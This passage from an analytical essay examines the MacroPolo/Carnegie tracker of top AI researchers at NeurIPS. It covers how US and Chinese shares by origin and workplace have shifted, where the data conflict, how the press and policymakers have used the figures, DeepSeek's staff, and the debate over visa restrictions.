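- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39 percent

Both results are about a point below China's full share as a workplace, because they leave out the few people who came from elsewhere.

The increase is about 13 points. If retention had stayed at 57 percent, the change in the origin share would have produced an increase of 6.3 points. If the origin share had stayed at 46 percent, the change in retention would have produced an increase of 5.5 points. The remaining 1.3 points come from the two changes together, since the higher retention rate also applies to the additional authors. Splitting those 1.3 points equally attributes about 6.9 points of the increase to the origin share and 6.2 to retention, or roughly half each.

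American visa policy can explain only part of China's gain on the United States. If retention had stayed at its 2022 level and every additional person who left had gone to the United States, China's share as a workplace would have been about 34 percent and the American share about 41 percent. The United States would still be ahead, but its lead would have shrunk from 19 points in 2022 to about 7 because the number of Chinese authors was growing anyway.

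### Shares and numbers of people

The American share fell, but the number of researchers working in the United States may still have grown, because the conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. A country's share could fall by half over that period while its number of authors doubled.

If there were about 5,000 authors in 2019, as Hsu estimates, some 2,950 of them worked in the United States and 550 in China. If Ma and Yang's sample is representative, about 8,800 of the 25,677 authors in 2025 worked in the United States and 10,400 in China. By this rough comparison, the number working in the United States roughly tripled, while the number working in China grew about nineteenfold.

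Retention in China roughly doubled in the six years after 2019, but the number of Chinese-origin authors working outside China also rose, from fewer than 1,000 to about 4,500. Although the United States has lost ground in the competition for these researchers, it has many more of them than it did in 2019.

We do not know how many of the additional authors are as good as the 2019 authors. Ma and Yang argue that people with accepted papers are still the field's elite, and compare them to the Navy SEALs. If the number of AI researchers worldwide also quadrupled, NeurIPS may select about the same fraction as before. If the field grew more slowly, NeurIPS is now less selective, which could explain some of the change in national shares.

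### Conflicting baselines

The most important disagreement in the table is about where people worked in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the Carnegie edition's figures as 46.4 and 27.1 percent. Both pairs of figures describe authors at NeurIPS 2022, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

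The choice barely affects China's rise, which is about 13 points either way, but it changes the pace of the US decline. With Sheehan and Zhuang's figure, the US share fell by 17 points from 2019 to 2022 and then by 8, so the decline slowed considerably. With the Carnegie figure, it fell by 13 points and then by 12, so the decline was almost steady. Projections beyond 2025 therefore depend on which figure is used.

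The other discrepancies are smaller. The second edition gives China 47 percent of researchers by origin in 2022, but Ma and Yang report a rise of 11 points to 57 percent, which implies 46. The two figures for the share working abroad in 2019 differ by 2 points. The first edition had 34 percent of Chinese-origin researchers in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang later gave 37 percent at Chinese institutions. None of these differences changes the direction of a trend, but they are a reason to give little weight to a change of 2 or 3 points between editions.

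### Another "Version 3.0"

The website archivemacropolo.org has its own, different version 3.0 of the tracker. The site used to hold a copy of MacroPolo's work with the closure notice on it, but now presents itself as the MacroPolo Archive, an independent research platform.

Its figures conflict. The tracker page puts the share of researchers educated in China at 38 percent, the home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, at 47 percent, and a third page, *AI Talent*, at 29 percent. The tracker page advertises data from NeurIPS 2025 but lists NeurIPS 2024 as its source.

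The site's figures also conflict with the Carnegie edition. On the site, only 11 percent of China-educated researchers work in China, while Ma and Yang found 69 percent. The site's *Methodology* page has no sample size or detailed coding rules. The Carnegie China edition is the continuation by MacroPolo's founder, and a figure from "version 3.0" of the tracker is worth checking against it.

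## How the tracker's figures are used in arguments about the United States and China

Journalists have used counts of NeurIPS authors to report both that China is losing its AI talent and that it is pulling ahead of the United States. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* presented Joy Dantong Ma's ten-year count as brain drain, because most of the Chinese researchers lived abroad. In March 2024, the New York Times covered the second edition under the headline "In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent." The two stories are compatible because the first was about where researchers worked and the second was about where they had studied.

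### In the press

The Times headline is right about the country of origin of top-tier researchers, where China led the United States by 47 to 18 percent in 2022, but not about the edition's other main comparisons. The United States still led as a place to work, and it narrowly led among the most elite researchers even by origin, 28 to 26 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024).

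Other outlets repeated some figures inaccurately. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* cited the Times as reporting that most of the world's AI talent still graduated from American undergraduate programs, but the Times had put the American share at about 18 percent.

Damien Ma presented the Carnegie edition to a wider audience in the fall of 2026. He explained why researchers matter in a video for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and wrote an article for the Washington Post in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the article under a headline stating that nearly 60 percent of top AI talent had studied in China and 41 percent ended up staying there to work. The 41 percent is a share of all researchers in the world sample. Among those with Chinese first degrees, 69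 percent work in China, though a reader of the headline could easily conclude that most leave.

MIT Technology Review's 2024 article has a similar problem because it gives countries of origin for the most elite researchers but workplaces for the top tier, and calls both groups "elite" or "top." It reports that the share of top-tier researchers working in the United States fell from almost three-fifths to two-fifths, a drop of 17 percentage points. It omits that the share among the most elite researchers fell by only 8 points, from 65 to 57 percent.

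The magazine also interviewed Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese, two of the edition's main authors. Huang attributed China's rise partly to its universities, which had greatly expanded their AI programs in the previous three years and now had some 2,000 AI majors. This is a weak explanation for the 2022 figures, because a student who entered a four-year program in fall 2019 would have graduated in 2023, after the conference. The new majors could have contributed more to the further rise by 2025.

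### In policy documents

The think tank ITIF used the second edition to argue for more visas. Its *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) argued that the United States was becoming more dependent on Chinese researchers while attracting a smaller share of the world's talent. It proposed giving foreign AI researchers a special category of H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, and funding university AI research with five years of federal grants.

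The data support the claim of growing dependence. People of Chinese origin rose from 27 to 38 percent of the researchers at US institutions, and sampling error is unlikely to explain an 11-point change. But ITIF also emphasized that they now outnumbered people of American origin, by 38 to 37 percent. If MacroPolo again sampled about 675 people, some 280 of them were at US institutions, and the 1-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the two groups were effectively tied.

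ITIF also wrote that American production of top researchers had slowed, but a falling share does not show that. The conference grew so much that the number of authors with American first degrees probably rose by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2022.

The proposal also covers many more people than the evidence does. ITIF wanted easier entry for AI researchers with a master's degree or higher, and cited a forecast by the consultancy Bain of 1.3 million American AI jobs by 2027. NeurIPS had fewer than 26,000 authors worldwide in 2025. The tracker is therefore relevant to a visa for leading scientists, but it provides little evidence about a shortage of AI engineers in general.

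A white paper from NSPC Batten (2026), a national security policy center at the University of Virginia, makes a more serious error. It states that only 11 percent of Chinese-educated top researchers work in China and concludes that the country has trouble keeping them. No edition of the tracker supports that figure. Retention was about a third in 2019, 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. The 11 percent may have come from the unofficial MacroPolo archive site, which gives the same figure, or from a mix-up with the share of *all* researchers who worked in China in 2019, which was also 11 percent.

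The center's companion sheet for the paper says that 72 percent of Chinese-educated researchers work at American institutions, and attributes the figure only to "one AI research tracker." The Carnegie figures imply a share of about one in four.

In January 2025, the White House Council of Economic Advisers made the broader claim in its *AI Talent Report* (2025) that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers. A copy of the report is in the council's material filed with a House hearing that May. Whether the claim agrees with the tracker depends on the meaning of "top." By origin, the United States was slightly ahead of China among the most elite researchers in 2022, but far behind in the top tier.

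### Other counts of AI researchers

The Economist made its own count at NeurIPS 2025 and found a smaller Chinese lead. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers had started out in China and about 37 percent worked there, compared with 57 and 41 percent in the Carnegie edition. 凤凰网 gives The Economist's share by origin more exactly as 51 percent, which is 6 points below the Carnegie figure. Both counts put China's retention rate at nearly 70 percent, so the 6-point gap by origin accounts for the gap of about 4 points by workplace. The two counts therefore differ mainly in how many authors they show as having studied in China. One possible reason is that the Carnegie edition relies on authors with full career histories.

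Digital Science, a research technology company, counted a much broader group. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the company found 30,000 active AI researchers in China, about three times the number of NeurIPS 2025 authors who worked there. The company used Dimensions, a database of publications, grants and patents, so its count can include people who publish in journals or at less selective conferences. Ellis does not define "active," and requiring one paper a year would give a different total from requiring five.

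The choice of database also affects the counts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, added a large Chinese-language database to its mainly English-language sources and warned that this could change its results. NeurIPS papers are in English, as are most of the sources in Dimensions, so both counts probably miss some researchers who publish only in Chinese, although few of those are likely to be among the world's best known.

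### The argument against visa restrictions

ITIF's case for more visas is a version of the argument that Sheehan made when the first edition came out. It has four steps:

1. Top researchers make a big difference to what a country can do in AI.
2. Many of the top researchers in the United States came from China.
3. If the United States restricts their entry, they or their successors will work elsewhere.
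4. Restrictions therefore weaken the United States in AI.

Supporters believe the Trump administration has neglected the issue. Kraus (2025) writes in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, largely avoided a question about recruiting the world's best researchers. At the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, He and Eckhardt complain that the White House's proposals for AI legislation conspicuously lack support for the AI workforce.

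### Researchers, chips and money

People who think that chips or capital decide the outcome will object to the first step of the argument. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026). The comparison leaves out state funding, so it probably exaggerates the gap. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), written under the Trump administration, credits the government with laying the groundwork for American dominance through innovation, infrastructure and deregulation.

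Recent history partly supports this objection. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Between 2022 and 2025, China overtook the United States as the country where more NeurIPS authors work. Having more authors was evidently not enough for China to take the lead in models, though the benefits of a larger workforce may take years to appear.

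People usually reply by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models surprised American observers in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart argue that the United States has focused its policy on computing power and export controls and now has to compete for people. DeepSeek's success suggests that good researchers can partly make up for a disadvantage in chips. We cannot tell how much, because we do not know what the same team would have built with more chips.

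Companies value both talent and computing power. The 2025 White House report estimates that labor accounts for 29 to 49 percent of total costs at labs training frontier models. The Quincy Institute (2026) argues that talent becomes a national advantage only when institutions can turn it into knowledge and products. If that is right, American wealth strengthens the argument for immigration, because a researcher can accomplish more with plenty of computing power, and the country loses more when she goes elsewhere.

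The argument assumes that researchers are important, but not that they are the most important factor. The Paulson Institute went further in its 2024 press release, saying that retaining top talent gives "the decisive edge." The tracker cannot show this, because it measures where researchers are, not what their countries achieve.

### Conference authors and model builders

The leading American companies publish little about how they build their best models. An engineer who has spent three years training such a model may have no recent paper at NeurIPS, while a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as a top-tier researcher. The tracker could therefore mislead readers about the people who matter most to the competition, even if its data on authors are accurate.

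DeepSeek's papers have long author lists, so Johnston and Zegart could study its staff directly. Their first study covered 223 researchers on five papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covered 356 researchers on seven papers. They traced the careers of 271 of these researchers and found that 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever held positions at Chinese institutions. The share would be 65 percent if all 85 people they could not trace had also stayed in China, and 41 percent if none had.

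This agrees with the Carnegie edition, which shows a Chinese workforce that trains mostly at home. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this when it says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model. In the first study, which covered that period, 24 percent of the contributors had ties to the United States. Stanford HAI, which published a policy brief on the study, says more carefully that nearly all of the researchers had studied or trained in China and that more than half had never left for schooling or work.

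The update also reports that 70.3 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers and would rarely have encountered someone who moved to California and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up started with people at American institutions, of whom 87 out of 100 stayed, and is much better evidence about how many leave.

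Evidence on American model builders is thinner. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the first study found that a few very highly cited people stood out at OpenAI, while citations were spread more evenly across DeepSeek's core team. Citations are an awkward measure here because people at secretive companies may stop publishing papers that others could cite. The consultancy BCG (2025) estimates that foreign workers fill nearly 40 percent of the US-based AI roles at leading American technology companies. That supports the claim that these companies depend on immigrants, though not specifically on Chinese ones.

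American companies' secrecy could also affect the comparison between countries. By the Carnegie figures, China had about 1,600 more NeurIPS authors than the United States in 2025. That gap would close if American companies employed about 1,600 more non-publishing researchers of similar ability than Chinese companies did. This is about 0.3% of the American AI workforce, which BCG puts at 488,000.

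### Where people go instead

The follow-up of the 2019 sample is a good reason to doubt that hostility drives established researchers away. Sheehan and Zhuang (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) report that several Chinese engineers and researchers described customs officials confiscating and searching devices belonging to them or their colleagues. Even so, few of the researchers in the sample left for China.

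Estimates differ on whether the United States is still gaining AI talent. The Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Fortune. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that arrivals of top talent now only match departures. But BCG found a net gain of 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, and the Carnegie edition shows a net gain of 2,145 researchers.

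These figures measure different things. BCG counts everyone who works in AI, most of whom are not leading researchers. The Carnegie figure is a running total, so it would stay positive for years even if nobody else came. The Stanford and Zeki figures are better for detecting a recent change in migration, but they do not show how much of that change visa policy caused. The pandemic and better jobs in China could have had the same effect.

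Graduate admissions may have the most lasting influence on where researchers work. Citing the tracker's second edition, MIT Technology Review reported that 80 percent of researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed to work there, and 90 percent of those who attended in China stayed in China. It concluded that countries could gain researchers by investing in graduate schools and attracting foreign students. This may well work, but some students choose a graduate school because they already want to live in that country. The percentages therefore overstate the effect of moving a student from one country's universities to another's.

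Many Chinese students whom the United States turns away will probably go to China, but people from other countries are less likely to do so. China's government has created the new visa for scientists and, as He and Eckhardt note, encouraged AI companies to attract skilled workers with equity and stock options. Even so, The Straits Times reported in 2026 that China was struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers, which fits the small number of arrivals in the Carnegie sample.

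Chinese policy may be making recruitment harder. According to NSPC Batten, senior AI researchers and executives now have to tell the government whenever they want to travel abroad, a rule that usually applies to fields such as defense technology. Young researchers abroad may worry that they won't be able to leave again if they go back.

When a Chinese researcher goes to China instead of the United States, the United States loses two researchers relative to China, because it has one fewer and China has one more. When an Indian researcher stays in India instead of moving to the United States, the relative loss is one.

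### Security and the transfer of knowledge

Even if restrictions left the United States with fewer researchers, they could be worthwhile if they kept enough knowledge out of China. Khang (2025), who works for the private intelligence company Strider Technologies, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had used talent acquisition, forced technology transfer and outright theft to build up its industries. Mahmood also warned of Chinese theft, but he named the ability to attract global talent as one of the American advantages that Chinese companies lack, so concern about theft is compatible with wanting more foreign researchers.

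ITIF's answer is to improve security and keep admitting people. That makes sense for preventing the theft of files and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it does less about what researchers learn legally and remember. Of the DeepSeek contributors in the 2026 update, 80 had at some point held an American affiliation, and most of those 80 now work in China. The 80 averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the study, though a few highly cited researchers can raise an average a great deal.

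Those 80 careers can be used to argue for opposite policies. A supporter of restrictions would say the United States should not have trained these researchers. Johnston and Zegart think it should have tried harder to keep them. The choice depends partly on how good they would have become without American training. The fact that 145 of their colleagues had no career outside China suggests DeepSeek could have found capable people anyway. If so, restrictions would deny China less than their supporters hope. They would also deprive the United States of the researchers who stay, who outnumber those who leave if the follow-up of the 2019 sample is a guide to later arrivals.

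Restrictions may also reduce joint research. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that work by teams from both countries had more impact, at a time when several policies discouraged such work. Some of that difference may arise because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily. But ITIF's description of the contest as largely zero-sum, in which every researcher the United States gains is one China loses, leaves out the benefits both countries get from working together.
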